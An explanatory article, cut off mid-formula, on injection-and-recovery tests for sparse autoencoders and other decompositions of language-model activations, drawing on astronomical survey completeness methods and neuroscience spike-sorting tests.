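# Injection-and-recovery tests for decompositions of neural network activations

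## What is being tested, and why a known answer is needed

An injection-and-recovery test measures how well an analysis method finds signals that researchers have deliberately added to the data. Astronomers test their search software this way, adding artificial objects to telescope data and counting how many the software detects. For neural networks, a researcher takes the vectors of numbers that a trained network computes, adds an artificial pattern of known direction, strength and frequency, and runs a method that breaks such vectors into simpler parts. The researcher then checks whether the artificial pattern appears among the parts. The test is useful because these methods can return millions of parts from a single language model, and there is no independent list to check them against.

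### Activations and features

Most language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a vector, called an activation, for every token at every layer. An activation may hold 768 numbers in a small model and many thousands in a large one. Researchers often take activations from the residual stream, which *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes as the running vector that a transformer's layers read from and write to. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so an activation from the middle of the network is a sum of all the earlier layers' outputs.

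The standard guess about what such a vector contains is the linear representation hypothesis. In the version of Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a network represents meaningful concepts, called features, as directions in the space of activations. "This text is in French" might be one feature and "this mentions a dog" another. An activation $x$ is then roughly a weighted sum,

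$$x \approx \sum_{j} a_j f_j,$$

where $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, scaled to length 1, and $a_j$ is its magnitude, the length of the vector that the feature adds. For most features $a_j$ is zero on most tokens. The share of tokens on which it is not zero is the feature's firing rate, $p$.

A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more than $n$ features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Levine gives the example of five features in a plane, with directions 72° apart like the points of a pentagon. If two neighbouring features are both active with magnitude 1, a readout along the first returns 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, instead of 1. The extra 0.31 is interference, which does little harm as long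 as few features are active at once. For any fixed tolerance of overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with $n$.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out a case that clearly shows how much it helps when features fire rarely. Two on-off features share a single dimension and point in opposite directions. A readout that ignores negative values gets both features right unless they fire together and cancel. If the features are independent and each fires with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^2$, which is one input in ten thousand at a firing rate of 1%.

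Researchers now disagree about whether real networks rely on superposition as heavily as the field long assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of a model's MLP layers (the blocks between its attention layers) are as sparse a set of features as the learned directions that researchers had built to replace them. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further, in passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition, and estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open model have one main job when positive and negative activity are counted separately. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, according to the Hindustan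 Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Researchers can run an injection test without settling this dispute, because they choose to make the artificial feature a direction, whatever the network's own features turn out to be.

### Three decompositions

A decomposition, in the sense that matters here, is any method that rewrites activations as combinations of learned directions. The most widely used is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a few out of many learned units, or latents. Its encoder computes how strongly each latent fires,

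$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent stays silent unless the activation points far enough along $w_i$. The decoder then adds up one direction $d_i$ per latent, plus a constant vector $c$:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise, on average over the data,

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

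The squared error penalizes inaccurate copies. The sum of latent activations, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes any firing and pushes most latents to zero. For this to work, the decoder directions need a fixed length, usually 1. Otherwise training could halve every $z_i$ and double every $d_i$, which would reduce the penalty without changing the copy. Templeton and colleagues instead prevent this by multiplying each latent's penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

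Many papers call the latents "features". That name is unfortunate because it implies that each latent's direction $d_i$ matches some feature direction $f_j$, which is what a recovery test is meant to check. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, had about 34 million latents, although about 65% of them never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. All three SAEs in that work used fewer than 300 latents on an average token and accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

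A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latent activations for each input, setting the rest to zero. This lets the researcher choose the number of active latents directly rather than tuning $\lambda$ to get it.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is much older and does not optimize for sparsity. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix, in decreasing order of eigenvalue. PCA therefore ranks directions by how much variance lies along them, regardless of whether that variance comes from rare large jumps or constant small fluctuations.

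Independent component analysis (ICA) models each activation as a mixture of statistically independent sources and uses the shape of the distribution to try to separate them. A common method rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, then searches for the rotation that makes the components' distributions as unlike a bell curve as possible. The reason is that a mixture of many independent quantities tends to look more like a bell curve than the quantities themselves do. A feature that is absent on most tokens and large on a few has a distribution far from a bell curve, so ICA is a reasonable method to try for finding it.

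Conventional PCA and ICA return at most as many directions as the activation has dimensions. Shi and colleagues give this as the main reason for turning to SAEs, which don't have this limit. But the extra latents are only candidates, with no guarantee that they are the network's features.

### Good reconstruction is not enough

When there is no limit on how many parts may be active, accurate reconstruction does not show that a decomposition has found the right parts. Any $n$ linearly independent directions, even random ones, can reconstruct every activation in $n$ dimensions exactly. Similarly, PCA with all its components retained explains 100% of the variance in any data set, whatever the underlying features are.

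Researchers hope that sparsity solves this problem, because if only a few dozen latents can fire at once, perhaps only the true directions will reconstruct the data well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on fully simulated data, where the true directions were known. Three of the four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7–9% of the true directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues also trained constrained SAEs on real activations from models including Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. For instance, they froze the decoder directions at random values, or required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. (Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The constrained SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared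 with 85% for fully trained ones, and scored 0.87, compared with 0.90, on how well a verbal description fits a latent.

These baselines are still partly trained. A direction with cosine 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular component of length 0.6 that training can orient freely, and Shi and colleagues note that the biases, the thresholds and whichever matrix is not frozen are also trained. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that ordinary SAEs learn nothing, but much stronger evidence that the usual scores would be almost as high if those SAEs had learned the wrong directions.

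The direct check would be to compare the learned directions with the true ones, but nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, call this lack a key obstacle to improving SAEs. Levine leaves open whether the directions an SAE learns are ones the network uses, or just a convenient set of axes in which its activations happen to have a short description. Reading through the latents by hand helps only partly, because it can show what a latent responds to but not which features have no latent. Templeton and colleagues, who read many latents this way, say that their own collection of features is incomplete.

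### Where a known answer can come from

One option is to simulate everything. The researcher invents a set of directions, decides how often and how strongly each one fires, and adds them up to make artificial activations. Conjecture, an AI safety company, did this in an early test of SAEs, using twice as many features as dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark is far larger, with 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, and it includes correlated features and hierarchies in which a "golden retriever" feature can fire only when the "dog" feature does. Because the researcher knows every direction and every firing, they can score a decomposition against all of them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same benchmark to audit the quality scores used for SAEs, arguing that only synthetic models let researchers compute an SAE's true quality.

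What simulation keeps from real networks is a handful of summary statistics. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the average length of their vectors to that of activations in Pythia-160m, a small open language model, but the features are linear by construction and their joint behaviour is a design decision. They accordingly treat the benchmark as a lower bar: an SAE that fails under such friendly conditions has little hope on a real model. Passing tells much less. (The vocabulary can mislead here. *SharedSAE* (2026) reports a "planted-ground-truth check" with 512 planted concepts, but the data around them are synthetic as well.)

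Training is a second source of known answers. Researchers train a chosen behaviour into an existing language model, and the result is called a model organism. The network and its activations are real, and the experimenter knows which behaviour was trained in. *How to train your model organism* (2026) sets three conditions for a good one: it must reliably show the behaviour, keep its general abilities, and have no obvious, unrealistic traces of the extra training in its prose or internal activations.

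The last condition is hard to meet. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 such models around three harmless quirks, including a set of false beliefs about baking cakes and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They tuned the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but how easily interpretability tools could expose the quirk still varied widely with the training method. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. A more basic problem for a recovery test is that the experimenter knows the behaviour but not the direction, if there is a single direction at all. When an SAE has no latent for the submarine habit, the SAE may have missed a feature, or the network may produce the habit in a way that no single latent should match.

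Models trained on board games present a milder form of this problem. A network that has learned to predict chess moves must keep track of the board, and the true position is always available for comparison. Shi and colleagues report that simple classifiers, trained on the network's activations with the correct answers as labels, scored 0.98 at reading off board properties, while the best SAEs scored 0.48 on how well single latents matched the same properties. The SAEs evidently captured only part of the information in the activations. But the known answer is again a list of properties, and their directions remain unknown.

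Adding directions to real activations provides a known answer within a realistic background. The researcher records activations from an ordinary model and adds a planted feature, which is an artificial direction with a chosen magnitude, at chosen positions. The recorded activations serve as the background and keep their real structure, including the network's own unlisted features. The decomposition has to separate the planted direction from these features. However, the planted feature differs from them because the network did not compute it and no later layer has learned to use it. If the researcher picks the positions at random, it also has no connection with the text. The known answer covers only the planted feature, so the features of the background remain unknown.

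No published study appears to have run this whole procedure on a language model's activations. The evidence on how it would turn out comes from simulated data, related experiments on real activations, and derivations.

### One planted direction

The smallest possible version of the test shows all the moving parts. Take a million activations of 768 numbers each from a small language model. Draw one direction $v$ at random and scale it to length 1. Choose a firing rate of $p = 0.001$ and a magnitude of $a = 5$. Then, for each position $t$, toss a biased coin $b_t$ that comes up 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and set

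$$x'_t = x_t + a\, b_t\, v.$$

About a thousand activations gain a vector of length 5, and the other 999,000 or so are unchanged. The Pythia activations that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used as a template have an average length of 28, so the added vector is noticeable but not overwhelming by comparison.

The tester then trains one SAE with, say, 4,096 latents on the altered million, giving it no information about $v$, and computes the cosine similarity between $v$ and each of the 4,096 decoder directions. The planted feature counts as found if the largest value is at least 0.8, and as missed otherwise. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.04 in absolute value, so a value of 0.8 is very unlikely to be luck. However, learned directions are not random, so a serious test has to check for accidental matches.

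A single yes-or-no result gives little information, so the full test repeats this procedure many times. It plants features in the background, fits a decomposition to the result, matches the learned directions against the planted ones, and computes a recovery rate for each combination of firing rate and magnitude. The recovery rate is the share of planted features that the decomposition found. If 60 of 100 directions planted at $p = 0.001$ and $a = 5$ pass the cosine threshold, the recovery rate at that setting is 0.6.

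## How astronomers inject and recover signals

Astronomers have run injection tests on very large surveys. Their procedures matter here, as does what they learned about turning a recovery rate into a count, although none of their results concern activations. The Kepler planet search is probably the best documented case.

### The Kepler planet search

NASA's Kepler space telescope recorded the brightness of about 200,000 stars roughly every half hour over four years. When a planet passes in front of its star, the star dims slightly. This dip, called a transit, recurs once per orbit. An Earth-sized planet crossing a Sun-like star blocks less than 0.01% of the light, so the most interesting transits are hard to tell from noise.

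Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV*, describe the software that finds these dips. It calibrates the camera pixels, adds up the pixels around each star to get a record of brightness over time (a light curve), and corrects the light curve for instrumental trends. Then it removes regular oscillations, rescales the noise to be equally strong at all frequencies, and searches for dips that repeat at a fixed interval. A detection needs at least three transits and a combined signal-to-noise score above 7.1. For $N$ equal dips of depth $\delta$, with noise $\sigma$ on each, the score is roughly

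$$\sqrt{N}\,\frac{\delta}{\sigma},$$

so a dip twice as deep as the noise scores 8 if it occurs 16 times. After each detection the software cuts the affected stretches out of the light curve and searches what is left.

To test the software, Christiansen and colleagues added simulated transits to the calibrated pixels, before any light curves had been built, and then ran the remaining stages as usual. Adding the transits this early is important because the correction for instrumental trends can flatten a real dip along with the trend, and a transit added after that stage would not show this effect.

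The final experiment injected one planet signal into the data for each of 146,295 stars. For most stars, the team drew the orbital period at random between 0.5 and 500 days, then chose the planet's radius to give an expected score between 0 and 20. Some of the resulting planets were impossibly large, but this was acceptable because the aim was to cover the full range from undetectable signals to easily detected ones rather than to match the Galaxy's real planets.

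A detection counted as a recovery only if its period and timing matched those of the injected signal, because the software might have picked up something else on the same star. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues, 2017) sets the matching rule. If the injected and detected periods agree to within 0.2%, at least 25% of the transits must overlap in time, and if they agree less well, 70% must overlap. A detection at half or double the true period can also count, under a stricter overlap rule. This allows for a common error in which the software finds the right dips but gets their spacing wrong by a factor of two.

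The software recovered 45,281 of the 146,295 planets, or 31%. This number means little by itself, since the team had deliberately planted many signals below the detection threshold and could have made the share higher or lower by planting fewer or more of them. The useful result is the curve of recovery against expected score $x$. Christiansen and colleagues fitted it with

$$C(x) = \frac{c}{\Gamma(a)} \int_0^{x/b} u^{a-1} e^{-u}\, du,$$

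which is a smooth S-shaped function (a cumulative gamma distribution) that climbs from zero to a plateau $c$. Here $\Gamma(a)$ is just a normalising constant. For stars with well-behaved noise, and for signals with at least four transits, periods under 350 days and transits shorter than 15 hours, the fit gave $a = 33.54$, $b = 0.2478$ and $c = 97.31\%$. Putting numbers into the formula gives these recovery rates:

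| Expected score | 6 | 7.1 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | 4% | 20% | 42% | 68% | 85% | 96% |

Signals near the threshold of 7.1 are sometimes recovered and sometimes missed. In ideal noise, a signal with an expected score of exactly 7.1 would pass half the time, since noise is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. The software recovered only 20% of such signals. Part of the shortfall arises because the search tries a finite grid of periods and start times, which never line up perfectly with the planted signal. Among recovered signals, the median measured score was 0.95 times the expected one. Even among strong signals, where the recovery rate levels off, the software missed almost 3%.

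A single recovery curve also averages over differences between stars. Recovery of strong signals levelled off at about 97% for stars with steady light and 90% for stars whose own variability produces slow, correlated noise. The main experiment injected one planet per star, so it could only measure averages. To see how individual stars differ, the Kepler team ran a test that needed less computation. It added transits directly to the finished light curves, with around 600,000 injections for each of about 100 stars. This test skipped the early stages of processing, but it showed how much recovery depends on the noise of the particular star.

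Earlier work found that several signals in one light curve could interfere with each other, because the software deletes data around each signal before looking for the next. Christiansen and colleagues therefore expected poor recovery on the parts of the camera that produce many spurious long-period signals, and were surprised to find almost no loss. Their explanation is that most planted planets had shorter periods than the spurious signals, so the software found the planets first. Recovery also changed considerably between software versions, and they insist that anyone using a planet catalogue use the recovery curve from the software version that produced that catalogue.

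### From a recovery rate to a count

The reason for measuring completeness, as astronomers call the recovery rate, is to estimate how many objects a search has missed. If $N$ real objects exist and the search finds each with probability $C$, it will find about $n = CN$ of them. Turning this around gives

$$N \approx \frac{n}{C}.$$

Ten detections at 25% completeness therefore imply about 40 objects, of which the search missed 30.

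Dividing the number of detections by the completeness only works if the planted objects resemble the real ones, or if the count is split finely enough that the resemblance hardly matters. Suppose a search recovers 90% of strong signals and 10% of weak ones, and the experimenter plants equal numbers of each, for an overall completeness of 50%. If the sky holds 100 strong objects and 900 weak ones, the search finds 90 of each, and dividing the total of 180 by 50% gives 360 objects instead of 1,000. Correcting each group separately gives the right total, 90/0.9 + 90/0.1 = 1,000. Thompson and colleagues warn about this problem in their own data, where the planted planets include far more with long periods than the detected ones do.

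The correction becomes unreliable as completeness approaches zero. With 100 real objects and a completeness of 1%, the search will find one object on average, but it has about a 37% chance of finding none. The estimate is 0 if it finds none, 100 if it finds one, and 200 if it finds two. Errors in $C$ also matter more at low completeness. If $C$ is uncertain by one percentage point either way, ten detections imply between 38 and 42 objects at a completeness of 25%, but between 333 and 1,000 at 2%. Where completeness is exactly zero, the search would find nothing however many objects existed, so the data cannot constrain the count. Astronomers should then either leave the count blank or state an assumption about how it continues from regions with better recovery.

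False detections distort estimates most in the same region. At 1% completeness, one false alarm adds a hundred nonexistent objects to the estimate. Thompson and colleagues cite earlier work in which the estimated number of small planets with Earth-like periods around Sun-like stars changed about tenfold depending on whether a few candidates were real.

### Measuring false alarms separately

Injections cannot measure how often a search reports a signal that isn't there. To measure that, the Kepler team needed data with realistic noise and no planets, which they made from the real light curves in two ways.

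One method was to turn the light curves upside down. A transit becomes a brief brightening, which the search does not detect, while noise that fluctuates equally in both directions still produces false dips. The other was to scramble the order of the data in blocks of a year, putting the fourth year first, then the third, the second and the first. Transits lose their regular spacing, but noise within each year stays intact. Inversion does not reproduce the false dips caused when cosmic rays suddenly reduce a pixel's sensitivity, because those drops no longer look like dips when inverted. Scrambling breaks up some artefacts that recur once per spacecraft year. The team also removed stars with known planet candidates or eclipsing binary stars, because their signals could leave unrealistic traces in the altered data.

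This produced 28,735 simulated false alarms. The team passed them to the Robovetter, a program that decides which of the search's detections to accept as planet candidates, and it wrongly accepted 119. It therefore rejected a share $E$ = 99.6% of them. To get from this to the reliability of the catalogue, meaning the share of accepted candidates that are not noise, let $N_{\mathrm{rej}}$ and $N_{\mathrm{acc}}$ be the numbers of real-data detections that the program rejected and accepted. If nearly all the rejected ones were false alarms, there were about $N_{\mathrm{rej}}/E$ false alarms altogether, and the number that slipped through was $N_{\mathrm{rej}}(1-E)/E$. The reliability is then

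$$R = 1 - \frac{N_{\mathrm{rej}}}{N_{\mathrm{acc}}}\cdot\frac{1-E}{E}.$$

A very good filter can still produce an unreliable list if real signals are rare enough. For weak signals with periods over 200 days, the Robovetter rejected 98.8% of simulated false alarms, yet only about 37% of the candidates it accepted were real by this estimate. The formula implies that it rejected roughly 50 signals for every one it accepted, so accepting just 1.2% of false alarms was enough for them to outnumber the planets. The reliability estimate is also quite uncertain, since inverted data alone gave 24% and scrambled data alone gave 51%.

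The full correction multiplies the count by reliability and divides it by completeness:

$$N \approx \frac{nR}{C}.$$

Ten candidates at a completeness of 25% give an estimate of 40 objects, and correcting for a reliability of 50% lowers it to 20. The completeness $C$ must cover the whole process, including real planets that the Robovetter rejects. That second stage, the Robovetter, lowered the combined recovery rate by 5–10 percentage points.

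Thompson and colleagues also checked the correction by making the acceptance rule stricter in steps, which raised reliability and lowered completeness, and recomputing the corrected number of weak long-period planets each time. The corrected number changed by only about one standard error, although the raw number of candidates fell substantially. If it had drifted as the rule became stricter, that would have meant at least one of the two rates was wrong.

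### Fake galaxies in real images

The Dark Energy Survey, which photographed about 5,000 square degrees of sky, tests its software with an injection program called Balrog, introduced in *No galaxy left behind* (Suchyta, Huff and colleagues, 2015). Balrog simulates a galaxy with a chosen brightness and shape, blurs it as the atmosphere and telescope would, includes the random noise of photon counts, and adds the resulting light to a real image pixel by pixel. The survey then runs its usual detection software on the altered image.

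Suchyta and colleagues chose real images over fully simulated ones because a simulation needs a model of everything that can go wrong, including cosmic rays, satellite trails, defective pixels and the spikes of light around bright stars. Real images already contain these effects, and a fake galaxy added to one may also land next to a real galaxy and overlap with it, as real galaxies do with each other. However, nobody knows the true properties of the real objects in the image, so the survey also maintains fully simulated images. Anbajagane, Tabbutt and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results*, describe these as less realistic but necessary for checking measurement biases when every object's true properties must be known. Similarly, planting features in real activations makes a test more realistic, but simulated activations are needed when every feature must be known.

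Astronomers space the fake galaxies apart so that the test doesn't measure errors caused by the fakes crowding each other. Suchyta and colleagues added only 1,000 objects at a time to each half-square-degree image and repeated the process 100 times. Anbajagane and colleagues, who injected 146 million objects across the whole survey, placed them on a grid with 20 arcseconds between neighbours. They counted a fake galaxy as found if the software reported an object within 0.5 arcseconds of its position. The detection rate fell from nearly 1 for bright objects to 0 for faint ones, as with Kepler.

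A match within half an arcsecond may still be a real galaxy that was already there. Suchyta and colleagues therefore ran the detection software both before and after the injection. If the first run had found something at the chosen position, they dropped the match as ambiguous, which removed about 1% of the catalogue. In a later round of injections, the survey team treated a blend between an injected object and a real one as a problem only if the injected object was fainter. Anbajagane and colleagues are stricter and flag every detected injection with a real object within 1.5 arcseconds, regardless of which is brighter, which excludes less than 0.2% of the sample.

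Another control is to run the whole injection pipeline with nothing to inject and compare the output with the ordinary catalogue. If the two match object for object, the extra processing doesn't create or lose objects. Without this check, a bug in the injection code could be mistaken for an effect of the injected galaxies.

In *Noise from Undetected Sources in Dark Energy Survey Images*, Eckert, Bernstein and colleagues (2020) injected realistic fake galaxies and compared their measured brightness and shape with the known input. The variance of the errors was up to 30% higher than predicted from photon noise and the camera's electronics. To find the cause, they used "ghost" injections, in which they ran Balrog without adding a galaxy and kept only the patches with no detected object. This gave them random, apparently empty patches of sky. When they compared different exposures of the same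 patch, the random noise averaged out, but a faint common signal remained. It came from stars and galaxies too dim for the software to detect individually. Adding this contribution to the noise model brought its predictions to within 5% of the measured variance.

Similarly, background activations can contain many real features that a decomposition never finds, and these could still disturb its recovery of a planted feature. A test that models the background as purely random noise would not account for this effect, just as the survey's standard noise estimate did not.

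### Blind injections and hybrid recordings

Physicists who search for gravitational waves have also tested their own judgement with blind injections. A few members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations were allowed to secretly insert a fake signal by moving the detectors' mirrors. In September 2010 a strong candidate appeared. The collaborations analysed it for about six months and drafted a paper announcing a discovery before the organisers revealed, in March 2011, that it was an injection. One such event can't produce a recovery curve, so the teams measure sensitivity with large numbers of openly simulated signals. But a blind injection tests whether people will recognise and correctly interpret a signal when they don't know the answer. The equivalent for a decomposition would be for one researcher to plant a feature and another, who doesn't know its direction or positions, to try to identify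 it by looking through the latents.

Injection tests on activations most closely resemble a test from neuroscience. An electrode array records the electrical spikes of many neurons at once, and a program called a spike sorter groups the spikes by neuron, usually without labelled examples. Each neuron produces a characteristic waveform across nearby electrodes, and many sorters learn these waveforms from the recording itself. To test a sorter, researchers build a hybrid recording by taking the waveform of a clearly identified neuron and adding it to a real recording at different electrodes and chosen times. They run the sorter and compare the spike times in the best-matching group with the planted times. If the group contains 900 of 1,000 planted spikes and 100 other spikes, a common accuracy score is 900/(900 + 100 + 100), or 82%. The waveform corresponds to a planted direction, the spike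 times to the positions where the feature is active, and the sorter to an unsupervised decomposition. However, neuroscientists can use a waveform from a real neuron, while nobody has a verified language model feature to use in the same way.

### What carries over to activations

Most of the experimental design carries over to neural network activations. A tester can plant features that range from undetectable to obvious, add them at the earliest stage of processing, fix the matching rule in advance, and report recovery separately for each combination of strength and frequency. The controls are also easy to copy. For example, decomposing the unaltered activations shows whether a learned direction would have matched the planted one anyway.

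Light from different sources adds up in a pixel, so astronomers can inject a fake galaxy by adding its light to the image after the survey has corrected the camera's nonlinear response. Adding a vector to an activation is the same arithmetic, but it lacks this physical justification, and its realism depends on the linear representation hypothesis. If a network represents some property in a more complicated way, the recovery rate for planted directions has no clear bearing on that property.

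Astronomers also know what their signals look like. Geometry determines the shape of a transit, and the details that the Kepler simulations left out, such as the mottled surface of the star behind the planet, are minor. Balrog takes its galaxies from longer exposures of small areas of sky, and Anbajagane and colleagues could check that the recovered fakes had nearly the same distribution of brightness, size and colour as the survey's real galaxies. No comparable catalogue exists for a language model's features, so the tester has to choose magnitudes, firing rates and contexts with much less guidance. This lack of guidance also makes any corrected count of natural features less reliable.

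The largest difference is how much the search adapts to the data. Kepler's software recomputes its trend corrections and noise scaling on the injected data, but the kind of signal it searches for and the threshold of 7.1 stay fixed. Balrog recomputes less, reusing the existing models of image blur, position and brightness calibration. An SAE trained on altered activations learns everything again. Each planted feature competes with the background's own features for a limited number of latents, and its presence may change which of those features the SAE learns. Astronomers keep injected signals apart by using one planet per star or placing galaxies 20 arcseconds apart, but the tester cannot separate planted features this way because all the features share the same few hundred or few thousand dimensions. Applying an already trained SAE avoids the retraining, but that SAE could not have learned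 a direction absent from its training data.

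## Planting a feature in real activations

To plant a feature, the tester replaces each recorded activation $x_t$ with

$$x'_t = x_t + a\, z_t\, v.$$

As before, $v$ has length 1 and $a$ is the magnitude. The signal $z_t$, which need not come from a coin toss, is 1 at the positions where the feature fires and 0 everywhere else. Researchers already make edits of this form for other reasons. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) selected SAE latents that seemed to respond to personal data and subtracted twice each latent's contribution from the activations of three language models, wherever the latent fired, to see whether the models would stop leaking names and phone numbers. An injection test uses the same arithmetic to check whether a decomposition can find the edit afterwards. The result depends heavily on the tester's choice of $v$, $a$ and $z_t$.

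### Choosing a direction

The simplest direction to plant is a uniformly random one. The tester draws one number per dimension from a standard normal distribution and rescales the vector to length 1. A learned direction is unlikely to match the planted one by accident, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any fixed direction, including those of the network's own features.

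The same property makes a random direction unusual. Lee and colleagues point out that it is almost certainly close to perpendicular to the surface on which nearby real activations lie. If $\Sigma$ is the background's covariance matrix, the variance along a direction $v$ is $v^\top \Sigma v$, and its average over random choices of $v$ is the total variance divided by the number of dimensions. Most of the variance lies in a minority of directions, and a random $v$ has only a small component in them. The 64 highest-variance directions out of 768 contain on average 64/768 of its squared length, or about 29% of its length.

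How lopsided the background is depends on where the tester records it. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured this with the effective rank,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k\Big),$$

where $q_k$ is the $k$-th singular value of the centred activations as a share of their sum. The effective rank equals the number of dimensions if all directions vary equally. It was about 90% of that number for the residual stream and about 60% for the outputs of attention layers. So it would be wrong to say that residual-stream activations leave most directions empty. But an effective rank of 90% still allows a good deal of unevenness. Take an invented background in which 77 of 768 directions share half the variance and the other 691 share the rest. Its effective rank is 91%, yet a direction drawn to follow the background's covariance meets fluctuations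 about 1.7 times as large as a uniformly random direction does. If the 77 directions hold 90% of the variance, the effective rank falls to 60% and the ratio rises to 2.8.

A uniformly random direction therefore usually makes the test easier, because there is less background to hide the planted feature. It can make the test harder when the pipeline favours directions in which activations vary a lot. For example, Wang and colleagues propose initialising every SAE decoder direction within the subspace where activations vary most, which helped cut the share of latents that never fire from 87% to below 1% in a large SAE. No latent would then start close to a planted direction that lies mostly outside that subspace.

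To draw a covariance-matched direction, the tester takes a vector $g$ of independent, normally distributed numbers, multiplies it by the matrix square root $\Sigma^{1/2}$, and rescales the result to length 1. In many middle layers, this fails unless the tester removes the direction with the most variance before computing $\Sigma$. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a few very large activations can put 70–99.9% of the variance along a single direction. In their GPT-2 data the share is 97%, so a covariance-matched draw would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with that direction, and a hundred planted features would be near-copies of each other. A cruder alternative is to draw $v$ at random within the leading principal components, much as *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*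 (2026) confined its edits to the top 64.

Planted directions that match the covariance of the activations are not obviously more realistic. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that the direction behind a model's next-token prediction is nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variance, and still 73–82° away from them at the final layer. Evidently, a direction can matter to the network even if activations vary little along it. Without a list of true features, it is sensible to run the test both with directions that match the covariance and with directions that don't, and compare the recovery rates.

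The tester can also set the angle to a known direction $u$, by choosing a random $w$ perpendicular to $u$ and taking

$$v = u\cos\theta + w\sin\theta.$$

This is the right design for measuring how a neighbour at a given overlap affects recovery, and $u$ can come from a natural feature or another planted one.

Finally, $v$ can be a decoder direction from an SAE that is not under test. Such directions behave differently from random ones, at least in their effect on a model's output. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the latent that Lee and colleagues had selected suppressed names more strongly than random directions did, but 14 of 20 other decoder directions from the same SAE suppressed them even more when applied at the same positions and strength. However, the background may already contain the feature. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the same activations from different random starts and found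 that 44–68% of decoder directions had a counterpart in another run with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Roughly half of all planted decoder directions could therefore count as found even if they had not been planted. The tester can discard directions that already have a match in the unaltered data, but the remaining directions are the ones on which SAEs disagree, and these may well be the least natural.

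### Units of magnitude

A magnitude of 5 means little until the tester compares it with the background. The comparison can use either the norm (length) of the activation or the standard deviation of the background along $v$.

GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI with 768-dimensional activations, shows how much the choice matters. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, report that activations at an early layer have a typical norm of about 56 and lie about 40 apart. The squared distance between two independent draws averages twice the total variance, so the total variance is about 40²/2 = 800. That is slightly more than 1 per dimension, which gives a standard deviation of 1.02 along a typical random direction. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page on one published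 SAE, lists an average norm of 149. The reconstruction error on the same page implies a standard deviation of about 2.5. A planted magnitude of 5 then looks like this:

| Background | Direction | Share of norm | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, early layer | random | 9% | 4.9 |
| GPT-2 small, early layer | holds 1% of the variance | 9% | 1.8 |
| GPT-2 small, early layer | holds 10% of the variance | 9% | 0.6 |
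| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | random | 3% | 2.0 |

The share of the norm is identical in the three GPT-2 rows, although the planted feature is far above the background in the first and indistinguishable from it in the third. Standard deviations are therefore a better guide to whether a decomposition could recover the feature. The share of the norm is more useful for judging how far the edit moves the activation, which matters if later layers will process it. A test report should give both measures.

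In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) change a model's behaviour by adding directions to its activations, a technique called steering. They set the strength of each addition as a fraction of the norm of the token's activation. In an injection test, that rule would add an enormous planted vector to each of the few enormous activations.

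Normalisation changes the magnitude again. The mildest form divides every activation by the same constant. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) does this because raw norms can differ by orders of magnitude between layers. This scales the planted feature and the background by the same factor, so the tester only has to adjust the recorded value of $a$.

Normalising each activation separately does more. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), the preprocessing step replaces each activation $h$ with

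$$\tilde h = \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

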